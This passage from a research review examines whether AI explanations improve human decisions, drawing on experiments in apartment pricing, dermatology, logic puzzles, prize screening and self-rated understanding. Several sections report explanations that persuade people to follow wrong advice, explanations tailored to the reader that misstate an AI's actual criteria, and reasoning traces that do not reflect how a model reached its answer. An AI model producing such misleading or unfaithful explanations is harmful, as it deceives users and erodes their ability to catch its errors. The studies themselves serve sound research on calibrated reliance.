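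If the button made no difference to the 400 people who did not read the explanation, the entire drop of 20 followers must have come from the 100 who did. The explanation then reduced reliance among readers by 20 percentage points (the overall 4 points divided by the one-fifth who read). A researcher who reported only the 4 points might think the explanation hardly mattered, even though it changed the decision of one reader in five.

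The calculation depends on the assumption that the offer affects only those who read. Statisticians call this an exclusion restriction. There are four non-readers for every reader here, so each percentage point by which the offer changes reliance among non-readers changes the answer for readers by four points:

| Effect of the offer on non-readers | Implied effect on readers |
|---|---|
| 5 points more reliance | 40 points less reliance |
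| none | 20 points less reliance |
| 5 points less reliance | none |

The assumption fails if people find the button itself reassuring. They may think that a system that offers an explanation is probably right, and follow it without opening the explanation. Something similar seems to happen with citations. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. Trust was lower when participants had checked the citations. The study measured trust rather than decisions, but it suggests that supporting material can influence people who don't read it. In the example, such an effect would partly hide how much the explanation had put off the people who read it.

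Offering an explanation can also give people information. According to his registered plan, when Chan offered some participants the explanation, he told them that the AI might use demographic details. Participants who declined the explanation had still received that hint, which might have made them more suspicious of the AI.

The assumption also depends on what counts as reading. The example text in the student study gives the AI's conclusion in its first sentence and its main reasons in the second. Someone who stops there may still change their mind because of those two sentences. If the researcher counts this person as a non-reader, the calculation attributes their change of mind to the people who read to the end.

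Even if the assumption holds, the 20 points apply only to the fifth who chose to read the explanation. The other four-fifths might have reacted to it differently. In Chan's experiment, the repayment bonus made people avoid explanations that might have given them a reason to override the AI, so those who looked may not react the same way as those who didn't would have. His plan also included groups that always saw the explanation and groups that never did. Comparing them removes the choice of whether to see the explanation, but participants who are shown it can still choose not to read it.

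## Does being shown a full explanation improve decisions?

People who read an explanation carefully may still decide no better than they would have with the model's answer alone. To test this, researchers give everyone the answer and give some people an explanation as well. These experiments can show whether an explanation changes how often people follow the model, and whether people who follow it more also get more decisions right. They compare what people are shown, and none of them measured gist endorsement.

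### A transparent model for apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest early test, four experiments with 3,800 participants who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model multiplied facts about each apartment by fixed weights and added up the results. It used either two facts (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights and others did not. Everyone saw all eight facts and the same predicted prices, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

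In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of ten ordinary apartments and then two odd ones, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms and which the model priced far too high. A comparison group had no model. Everyone else guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the model that used two facts about each apartment were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow it more closely on the ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped because its estimates were better than theirs. On the two odd apartments, people who could see the weights corrected the model's mistake less than people who couldn't.

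The second experiment repeated these results with lower prices. The third and fourth suggest a possible reason for the disadvantage of seeing the weights. When participants had to estimate each price before seeing the model, those with the transparent model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a text pointing out which apartments were unusual, the disadvantage almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the extra bathroom.

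The weights fully explain the predicted price, since anyone with a calculator could use them to reproduce it. The model applied its formula correctly, but its prediction was wrong because the formula didn't suit apartments like these. Participants could only notice that by thinking about the apartment. The added text was closer to a gist intervention than the weights were, because it gave people information about the case that affected whether they should trust the prediction.

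Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several kinds of explanation in a strategy game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce people's overreliance on the system and sometimes increased it, although people finished faster.

### Persuasive explanations from a language model

The explanations in those studies predate language models that could write a fluent argument for almost any answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested such arguments on 320 people. Half the participants read tables of facts about adults and judged whether each adult earned more than a certain amount. The other half judged whether secondary-school students had passed a course. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

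All participants saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the sets of cases the researchers drew on, its predictions were right for roughly two-thirds of the students and three-quarters of the adults. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations appeared word by word to discourage people from skipping them.

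Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four groups (p = .44), but reliance did. People with neutral explanations followed the prediction significantly more often than people without any (p = .03), and mild persuasion had a similar but less certain effect. Extreme persuasion raised reliance less, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, the increase in following wrong predictions was at least as large as the increase in following right ones, which may explain why the extra reliance did not improve accuracy.

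When there are only two possible answers, following right advice always produces a right answer and following wrong advice always produces a wrong one. If the model is right in a share *p* of cases, the effect of an explanation on accuracy is therefore

*p* × (change in reliance on right advice) − (1 − *p*) × (change in reliance on wrong advice).

Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and an explanation raises reliance on both right and wrong advice by 5 percentage points. Decision accuracy then rises by 2 points (3.5 minus 1.5), although people are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the explanation instead raises reliance on right advice by 3 points and on wrong advice by 7, accuracy stays the same (2.1 minus 2.1). People follow the model 4.2 points more often, but the gap between their reliance on right and wrong advice shrinks by 4 points.

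Marusich and colleagues' results would fit either example. Each of the four explanation conditions had 80 people making 20 decisions each, so chance alone gives the difference in accuracy between two conditions a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed a 2-point gain. Its results are better evidence against a large benefit from these explanations than against any benefit at all.

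### Screening entries for an innovation prize

Participants in that experiment had no stake in the students' results. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, which organises competitions for projects with a social purpose. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 other screeners evaluated 48 entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation on each entry, and some saw the recommendation and a written rationale for it.

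The main result in the 2026 version of Lane and colleagues' paper is that recommendations without explanations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not, despite inducing higher compliance" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). People who read the explanations were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject an entry, so they turned down substantially more good entries. Lane and colleagues conclude that people relied on the explanations instead of doing their own checking, and so less often overruled the model when they should have.

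The imbalance may arise partly because rejections are easy to justify. Almost every early project has an unproven technology or a thin budget, so a rationale that mentions such a weakness will usually be true. A screener who confirms that the budget is thin may take this as support for the recommendation, although many of the best entries have the same weakness.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) calls withholding rationales altogether the cleanest design for screening, and suggests using AI to write the strongest possible case for an idea before people score it. Data from 48 entries to one competition are limited support for such strong recommendations. The experiment also counted a decision as good if it agreed with an independent panel of experts, who can be wrong about which projects will succeed. The results also differ somewhat from those in a conference version, *Narrative AI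 and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), which reported that screeners did better with either kind of AI support than without any, but already warned that rationales might lead people to reject promising and unconventional projects.

### Skin diagnosis by laypeople and physicians

The dermatology study that Columbia DBMI describes allows a closer look at right and wrong advice. It was first released as a preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In its first experiment, 623 laypeople each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus (a mole), once with the AI's help and once without it. The AI was always right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two.

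Everyone saw the AI's prediction. One group also saw how confident the AI was, and the others saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by a language model. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of support added to people's unaided accuracy:

| Support | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All photographs |
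|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Since there were only two possible answers, these changes are also changes in reliance. Compared with the basic prediction, the written explanation made people 4.8 points more likely to follow right advice and 6.5 points more likely to follow wrong advice. The written explanation still had the best overall result because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people had reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the advantage would have shrunk, and it would have disappeared once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time (where 4.8 × 0.58 roughly equals 6.5 × 0.42). Even at the AI's actual accuracy, the advantage over the basic prediction is uncertain, because the 95% confidence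 intervals for the overall gain overlap (5.3 to 10.1 points with the written explanation and 2.3 to 7.3 with the basic prediction).

A specialised image classifier made the predictions, and a different model, GPT-4V, then wrote the explanations. These gave reasons why someone might call the mole a melanoma, but did not describe how the classifier had reached its prediction. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of arguments for an answer than about the effect of explaining how a model reached it. Many of the explanations that chatbots give are probably also arguments of this kind.

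Physicians reacted differently in the second experiment, in which 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diseases for each image. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Without help, the physicians put the correct disease first 11.5% of the time. The basic prediction raised that by 25.8 percentage points. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the written explanation raised it by 17.7 points, and the difference between the two was not significant. The explanation did not make the physicians more accurate than the prediction alone did, but it brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

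Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient because they benefited from written explanations whether the AI was right or wrong. Their medical knowledge may well have protected them, but they also started at only 11.5% accuracy, which left little room for a wrong answer to make them worse. The laypeople started at 69.7%, so a convincing wrong answer could lower their accuracy much more. Xu and colleagues warn that the two experiments are not directly comparable, since the physicians had a harder task with many more possible answers.

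When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. This fits the third apartment experiment, where people who had already estimated the price were better at correcting the transparent model.

Other explanations may be more useful to doctors. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, report a benefit from explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning. The lack of a gain among the primary care physicians therefore does not show that explanations are unhelpful throughout dermatology.

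### Visual puzzles and logic questions

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from an experiment in *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which compared several kinds of support on two tasks. In the first, people completed a three-by-three grid of shapes by choosing the missing panel from eight options. In the second, they answered verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants earned money for each right answer.

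A preliminary study with 27 people separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Participants solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, either a heat map or text. They could change their own answer at each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) and rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

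Cohen and colleagues then gave different support to different people, with 20 participants per group and ten questions each. The AI was right on six questions and wrong on four. They counted a recovery when someone rejected the AI's wrong answer and also chose the right one:

| Task and support | Followed right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, with the AI's probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
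| Puzzles, with the AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, with the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic, with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, with the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, people shown explanations followed right advice more often than people shown probabilities (101 of 120 times against 91) but recovered from wrong advice less often (13 of 80 times against 30). Overall, the group with explanations was right 57% of the time, less than the group with probabilities (60.5%) but slightly more than people who saw only the AI's answer (53.5%).

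It is hard to tell how strong the evidence is for the apparently large gap in recovery. *The Persuasion Paradox* reports a highly significant difference in recovery across the conditions, but the test statistic (50.55) is the same as the one for accuracy, which suggests that somebody copied one of the two results by mistake. The logic results also have the same statistic for both measures (22.30), so we should be cautious about the recovery figures there too.

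A low recovery rate also does not necessarily show overreliance, because someone who rejected the AI's wrong panel but picked another wrong one did not count as having recovered. The puzzles were hard, and people without any help solved them only 24.6% of the time. The probabilities may have helped because they contained information about the right answer. If the AI gave its first choice 40% and another panel 35%, a doubtful participant would know which alternative to try, whereas the written explanation supported only the first choice.

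The benefit on the logic questions is more convincing. People shown the AI's own explanation were right 72.5% of the time, significantly more often than any other group. The AI was right 60% of the time, so following it more often could not alone have raised their accuracy above that. They must have used the explanations, or the questions, to find some of its mistakes.

Explanations may not always help with verbal logic. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) also used LSAT questions, along with book and beer reviews that people classed as positive or negative. People and AI together did better than either alone on every task, but explanations did not appear to improve results further, whether an AI or an expert wrote them. Cohen and colleagues used better language models but only ten questions. If the explanations for the four wrong answers happened to have obvious gaps, explanations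 could have helped much less with another set of questions.

Cohen and colleagues originally gave their paper a title stating that explanations fail to improve performance. They have since renamed it *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making: Different Strategies for Different Tasks*, which is a fairer summary of the data. They suggest that a written explanation is easy to use when the task is also in words, whereas the reader of an explanation about shapes has to keep turning words back into a picture.

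### Can the reader check the answer?

Another proposal is that explanations help when they let the reader check the answer. Suppose an AI says that 8,633 is not prime. If it explains that 89 × 97 = 8,633, anyone can confirm the answer with a calculator, without trusting the AI. If it explains that most numbers of that size are not prime, the reader has a reason to believe the answer but no way to check it. Explanations like the first should help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, while explanations like the second should make them accept right and wrong answers alike more often.

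The logic questions fit this proposal well. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text and notice when one doesn't follow. The predictions about students and incomes also fit. The facts in the table aren't enough to determine whether a particular student passed, and an explanation can only indicate which of them seem important.

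Checking an explanation is different from checking an answer. Xu and colleagues describe an unusual, benign mole that the AI mistook for a melanoma. According to the written explanation, "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A layperson could see in the photograph that this was more or less true, but couldn't tell whether it indicated melanoma without the medical training to know how often such benign moles look asymmetrical.

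*Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment with 160 people in which incorrect explanations did harm even though they came with correct advice. A mistake in an explanation does not necessarily mean the answer is wrong.

The visual puzzles are harder to reconcile with the proposal. If the AI claims that the number of triangles increases by one along each row, the reader can count them. Yet people shown these explanations had the lowest recovery rate. Perhaps counting shapes while following a text takes too much effort, as Cohen and colleagues suggest. The competition entries raise a similar difficulty, because screeners could have compared the rationales with the entries in front of them but apparently accepted the rationales instead. So even when a check is possible, it has to be easy enough that people do it, and they need some reason to want to.

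With these additions, the proposal explains most of the results, but partly because we can add a condition whenever a result doesn't fit. It also doesn't easily explain why people who read the experts' explanations of the logic questions were right only 55.5% of the time, since those explanations should have been about as easy to check as the AI's.

A fair test would vary only how easily people can check the explanation, for the same question and answer. One group could read that an LSAT answer is correct because it "best matches the author's reasoning", and another could read an equally long explanation that quotes the sentence it depends on. If the proposal is right, the second group should follow correct answers at least as often and wrong answers less often. None of these experiments made that comparison. They differ in task, participants, AI accuracy and kind of explanation, any of which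 could account for the pattern.

### Who will decide correctly?

An explanation can change how people respond to a model without making their responses more accurate. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a study in which an AI read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. People overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation showed that it had used words such as "he" and "she" than when it showed words related to the job. But those overrides were no more accurate than the others. Participants had learned that the AI might be biased, but not whether it was wrong about the person in front of them.

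Knowing that someone was shown an explanation doesn't help much in predicting whether they will decide correctly. If a layperson is classifying a mole, knowing that she has a written explanation instead of a basic prediction raises our estimate of her chance of being correct by about 3 points. That small figure combines a larger benefit when the AI is right with a larger harm when it is wrong. We could predict much better if we knew whether the AI was right, but in real use we would then hardly need her judgement.

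Exposure to an explanation also can't predict who will succeed among people who all received one. On the logic questions that the AI got wrong, participants given its explanation found the right answer 38 times out of 80. Predicting who would succeed would take a measure that varies from person to person, such as an answer to a question.

Cohen and colleagues' preliminary study includes an example of such a measure. In 206 cases, a participant's first answer to a puzzle differed from the AI's. After seeing the AI's answer, participants switched to it 81.8% of the time if they had given their own answer the lowest confidence rating, and 35.9% of the time if they had given it the highest. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of switching by about 0.58. This relation did not differ detectably between people who then saw a text and those who saw a heat map.

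Confidence in a first answer is not gist endorsement, and this was an exploratory analysis of 27 people. Still, confidence is a response, and it distinguished participants who followed the AI from those who did not far better than most of the explanations in these experiments did. However, it predicted reliance rather than accuracy. The percentages that Cohen and colleagues report imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 cases, or just over half, so even knowing exactly which participants would switch would have been little help in predicting which of them would end up with the right answer.

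## Does saying that an output makes sense show that it was understood?

Researchers can easily ask people whether an output or its explanation made sense to them, and the answers vary from person to person. In the misinformation experiment, people who rated the tool as more interpretable also distinguished the links better, although careless answering could have produced the same pattern. Such a rating is a claim about one's own understanding, so it can be checked against a test of that understanding. The few studies that collect both either compare the two responses from the same people or compare how different material affects ratings and performance. The ratings don't measure gist endorsement because they don't refer to a particular gist.

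### Ratings checked against a test

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 online participants a series of line charts and asked which of two classes, A or B, an AI would assign to each. There was no real AI. The researchers had built each chart from random ups and downs, then added a peak (class A) or a dip (class B) at a random place. Some of the random peaks and dips were about as large, so people could hardly find the added one unaided. Coloured highlighting marked the part of the line the AI had supposedly used, but did not show how that part determined the class. Participants had to work that out over 20 practice charts, seeing the AI's answer after each guess. They then predicted its answers to 20 more charts without feedback.

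Each participant saw highlighting at one of four levels of correctness. At 100%, the highlighting was in the right place. At the other levels, the researchers had shifted it sideways, so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the added peak or dip. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used:

| Correctness of highlighting | Average share of predictions right | Could state the rule |
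|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, but the difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance. The averages also don't show how split the participants were. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 charts, while many of the others did little better than guessing. At the two lowest levels, nobody correctly predicted more than 15.

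Some people could predict the AI's answers without being able to state its rule. Of the 23 good predictors, 12 mentioned local peaks and dips, 9 described something else, such as the overall trend, and 2 reported no pattern. The last 11 may have learned what each class looked like without being able to describe it. Stating the rule but predicting poorly was less common at this level, where 12 of the 14 people who stated the rule also predicted well. At 85% correctness, only 8 of the 17 who stated it predicted well. Baer and colleagues point out that short answers are hard to score, because a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. A rating of understanding could therefore match the results of only one of two reasonable tests.

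Participants also rated their own understanding, and those ratings fell much less than their performance did. When the highlighting was fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 40% (about 20 people) when it was 70% correct and 37% (about 18 people) when it was 55% correct. Only four people in the 70% group and two in the 55% group could state the rule, so at least 16 people in each group claimed an understanding that they could not put into words, and none of them predicted well either. Some had probably found a pattern in the wrong part of the chart, so the explanation may have made sense to them even though they had not understood how the AI decided.

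Among people with fully correct highlighting, ratings on five statements about the explanations correlated with prediction accuracy at .28 to .43. When the highlighting was less correct, most of the correlations were close to zero. Baer and colleagues conclude that self-ratings were informative only when the explanations were fully correct. They may be right, but accuracy scores at the lowest levels of correctness could hardly have correlated with anything, because when nearly everyone is guessing, most of the differences between people's scores are luck. By a rough calculation from the reported averages and standard deviations, luck accounts for about 15% of the differences with fully correct highlighting, a third at 85% correctness, and 70% to 80% at the two lowest levels. The near-zero correlations at 85% are therefore better evidence for their conclusion, though with 51 people in each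 group, the estimates are imprecise.

These participants predicted an AI's decisions but made none of their own. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) gave 80 people a task closer to everyday use, checking a language model's answers to maths word problems. Each person saw four answers, two right and two wrong. Of the 80, 43 saw the model's ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and the other 37 saw reasoning designed for people checking it. Each step in the second version had a stated goal, its assumptions and an intermediate result, and clicking on a step highlighted the earlier ones it relied on. Participants who thought an answer was wrong could say where the mistake was, and the model would then try again.

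| Measure | Reasoning designed for users | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| First answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers corrected after feedback | 36% | 60% |

Only the differences in ease of use and usefulness were statistically significant. Even this evidence is modest, because Schröppel used one-sided tests for the ratings but two-sided tests for performance. With a two-sided test, the p-value for the difference in usefulness would be about .09.

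The group with the redesigned reasoning did worse on both measures of performance, though the differences could be due to chance. The last row covers only people who spotted at least one mistake, which was 13 of the 37 (35%) with the redesigned reasoning and 24 of the 43 (56%) with the ordinary kind. That difference is also not quite significant, at about p = .06. The experiment was too small to rule out a slight benefit, but it provides no evidence that people who found the format more useful were better at finding errors. Schröppel suggests that the redesigned reasoning was about three times as long as the ordinary kind, and that this may have offset its advantages.

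The ratings of usefulness and ease may have been accurate, since separate steps may well be pleasant to work with. But average trust was above 6 out of 7 in both groups, even though half of the first answers were wrong and participants misjudged about a third of them.

### Ratings with no test to check them

Many studies collect only ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) asked whether a language model could help people read the charts that engineers use to explain other models. Their 128 participants considered seven cases, including a prediction of someone's heart-attack risk and an inspection of a circuit board for defects. They saw each chart once on its own and once with text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order.

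With the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both increases were highly significant. The increases were slightly larger (0.43 and 0.30 points) in an earlier version of the experiment with 63 people and texts written by GPT-4o.

Truss and colleagues then tested whether perceived understanding accounted for the increase in trust. People whose ratings of understanding rose more tended to show larger rises in trust. This relation accounted for 0.239 of the 0.255-point increase in trust, and the remaining 0.016 was indistinguishable from zero. We would expect this result if the text helped people understand the model and understanding led them to trust it, but also if the text simply made a good impression and people raised both ratings together. The researchers controlled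 who saw the text when, but they could not control whether people understood it.

The researchers did not test whether people actually understood the output. They acknowledge that logical-sounding text could make readers think they understand it when they don't, and they recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses.

Some details of the experiment make it plausible that at least part of the effect is an illusion of understanding. The text about the circuit board is nearly 200 words long and would take most people most of a minute to read. Yet on average people spent only about 5% longer on pages with a text, a difference that was not significant. They may have spent less time working out the chart, or many may have skimmed the text. The circuit-board text also ends with the claim that such highlighting raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That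 is a good reason to trust the system, but someone can accept it without understanding how the system works. The circuit-board case had the largest increase in perceived understanding (0.53 points).

Participants may also have overrated themselves. Nearly 60% said they used explainable-AI tools at least weekly, which is surprising for an online sample that excluded people with doctorates to avoid specialists. In the misinformation experiment, people who claimed more data-science experience reported fewer of the tool's figures correctly, so such self-descriptions may be unreliable.

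Low ratings are no easier to interpret. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, asked 100 people to rate reasoning traces, which are the intermediate text that some language models produce before an answer. The questions were about overlapping events, such as where a man was also employed while he worked for a particular university. Each participant saw five examples of one kind of trace:

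- the original trace from DeepSeek R1, a model known for long and wandering reasoning;
- a summary of that trace by another language model;
- an explanation that a language model wrote afterwards;
- a short trace, built by fixed rules, that named the relation in time and quoted the relevant fact.

The table shows some of the ratings from the four groups of 25:

| Rating (1 to 5) | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Rule-built trace |
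|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

These figures are probably averages. Bhambri and colleagues call them medians, but a median of whole-number ratings would not be a value like 3.31. Their shorter paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), reports the same ratings, so it is not a replication.

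The researchers also trained four small language models on each kind of trace and measured how many questions the models then answered correctly. For three of the four, the R1 traces led to the highest accuracy, even though people found them the hardest to follow. The rule-built traces, which people rated highest, were the worst training material.

This is evidence that readers' ratings are a poor guide to what helps a model learn, but it is little evidence of whether the ratings reflect readers' understanding. The accuracy measured was the models'. Readers did not have to answer the questions or spot a wrong answer, so we don't know whether people with the R1 traces understood less or only worked harder. The result also doesn't mean that a clear trace comes with a worse answer. A summary of an R1 trace was much easier to follow than the original, and a developer could train a model on the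 original and show users the summary, which is the kind of separation Bhambri and colleagues recommend.

Another of their results casts more doubt on the ratings. They trained some models on deliberately wrong traces followed by right answers. On the questions about overlapping events, one model answered correctly 63.9% of the time after this training, compared with 52.9% after training on correct traces. Yet it identified the relevant fact in only 57% of its traces, compared with 79%. A model can therefore write a wrong reason and still reach the right answer. Readers who say that a trace helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion are assuming that the trace contains the real reason, which they can't check by reading it.

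### Explanations fitted to the reader

A person may also agree with an explanation because it repeats what that person already thinks is important. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested this with 167 participants and three tasks: an objective one, a subjective one and a high-stakes one. They estimated which criteria each participant used to decide, then varied how closely the AI's explanations matched those criteria. The formula appears in a Japanese slide presentation by mei28 (2026), *利用者の判断基準に合わせた説明は人の意思決定を誘導するか*:

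criteria in the explanation = α × (user's criteria) + (1 − α) × (AI's criteria)

Here α takes five values from 0 to 1 and sets how far the weights in the explanation shift from the AI's to the user's. Suppose an AI recommends a flat and gives 80% of the weight to price and 20% to location, while the user would do the reverse. When α is 0, the explanation lists the AI's actual weights. When α is 0.5, it incorrectly lists price and location as equal. When α is 1, it incorrectly lists location at 80%, which matches the user's own weighting. The flat and the recommendation are the same each time.

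In the objective and subjective tasks, participants agreed with the AI's advice more often as its explanations more closely matched their own criteria. In the high-stakes task, a closer match mainly raised subjective ratings and did not improve decisions. A closer match also made participants more alike in how easily the AI could influence them, so a person's usual caution may protect them less from an explanation tailored to them. Participants found inaccurate tailored explanations much less acceptable in the high-stakes task than in the subjective one, and they generally expected to be told about them.

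The experiment compared explanations shown to people and measured their agreement with the AI's advice, not with a stated gist. Still, it suggests how someone could come to endorse a slanted gist. A person who wants to live near work will readily agree that "this flat suits you because it is close to your office". That agreement may reflect a correct understanding of the advice if the AI considered the commute, but if the AI ignored the commute, the person has agreed with a false account of the advice because it matches their own priorities.

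An explanation can mislead when it is fitted to its reader. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that output that follows best practice in explainable AI can also deceive people, because they overtrust explanations and systems that seem transparent. They demonstrate this in a user study.

### What endorsement predicts when the output is false

Gist endorsement should predict decisions whether or not people have understood the output correctly. As with the mistaken gists in the flu survey, endorsing the gist of a false output should predict the wrong decision. A comprehension test could predict decisions less well, because someone may restate a false output perfectly, see that it is false and ignore it. A rating of how much sense the output made could also predict less well, because it doesn't record which meaning the person took from the output.

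The objection is that fluent or flattering text can produce agreement whether or not the output is right. This combines two worries. Such text may lead people to believe a false gist and act on it, as laypeople did when written explanations made them follow more of the AI's wrong skin diagnoses, or it may only make people more willing to tick "agree".

Suppose the tool from the misinformation experiment wrongly labels an ordinary article as part of a campaign. Of 100 people who read a plain message, 40 endorse its gist. Nine in ten of those who endorse it flag the article, as does one in ten of the others, making 42 flags. Another 100 people read a polished message, and 80 endorse the gist. What happens next depends on what the extra 40 endorsements mean:

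| Message | People who endorse the gist | People who flag the article | Share of endorsers who flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40 | 42 | 90% |
| Polished, and people believe the gist | 80 | 74 | 90% |
| Polished, and the extra people only tick "agree" | 80 | 42 | 50% |

In the second row, polish has made decisions much worse, but endorsement still predicts them as well as before. In the third, the extra endorsers behave like people who did not endorse the gist, so decisions are no worse than with the plain message, but endorsement predicts them much less well. The worse decisions and the weaker prediction therefore come from different people. When someone believes a fluent falsehood and acts on it, endorsement should predict that decision.

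The results of Yang, Kagawa and Baba hint that both can happen. In the objective and subjective tasks, fitted explanations changed how often people agreed with the advice, which resembles the second row. In the high-stakes task, they mainly changed subjective ratings, which is closer to the third row. If gist endorsement follows the same pattern, it would predict decisions least reliably where they matter most. However, people with a lot to lose may think harder before endorsing a gist.

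In either version, endorsement does not test whether the output is true, or even whether the person has understood it. A moderator who knows the article's usual readers might agree that "the tool indicates a campaign", disagree that "this article is part of a campaign", and flag nothing. A researcher who scores agreement with the second sentence as understanding would conclude that she failed to understand the output, although she read it correctly and noticed that it was wrong. Her disagreement would still correctly predict that she won't flag the article.

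## How should a study compare gist endorsement with full explanation?

A study comparing gist endorsement with full explanation has to record what people see, what they take it to mean, whether they understand it and what they decide. No published experiment appears to have recorded all of these for the same participants, and most papers on explainable AI don't report any tests with people.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched titles and abstracts in a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 also contained a phrase such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation". The researchers read those and found that 128 of them, or 0.7% of the total, included some kind of test with people. (A news article by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work, gives the number as 126.)

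The true share is probably higher, because the search terms did not include "user study", a common name for such a test. The abstract by Baer and colleagues mentions only a "user study", so the same search would have counted their paper as having no human test. Suh and colleagues also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had tested with users. Even when researchers run a test, they may learn little from it. Many of the 128 papers relied on questions such as "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", and 13 did not report how many people took part.

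### Four groups of participants

Suppose participants use a tool like the one in the misinformation experiment to decide which news articles to send to an investigator. For each article, the tool shows the percentage of shares that came from the most active 10% of accounts, next to the average for other articles. In training, all participants learn that an unusually high percentage can be a sign of a coordinated campaign. In the 2024 experiment, only the gist group learned this.

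The researchers then randomly assign each person to one of four groups, which differ in the text that comes with every output:

| | No full explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No gist | 140 words of filler | 120 words of explanation, 20 of filler |
| Gist | 20 words of gist, 120 of filler | 20 words of gist, 120 of explanation |

The gist might be "Far more of the shares came from a few accounts than is normal". The explanation describes how the tool ranked the accounts and added up their shares, and which accounts contributed most. The filler is facts that don't help with the decision, such as when the tool was built. It equalises the amount of reading but could bore people, so a pilot should check that participants who read the filler decide about as well as those who see only the output.

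Each participant should stay in the same group throughout. Someone who has read the gist of ten outputs has learned what a high percentage means, and will still know it when the eleventh output comes without a gist.

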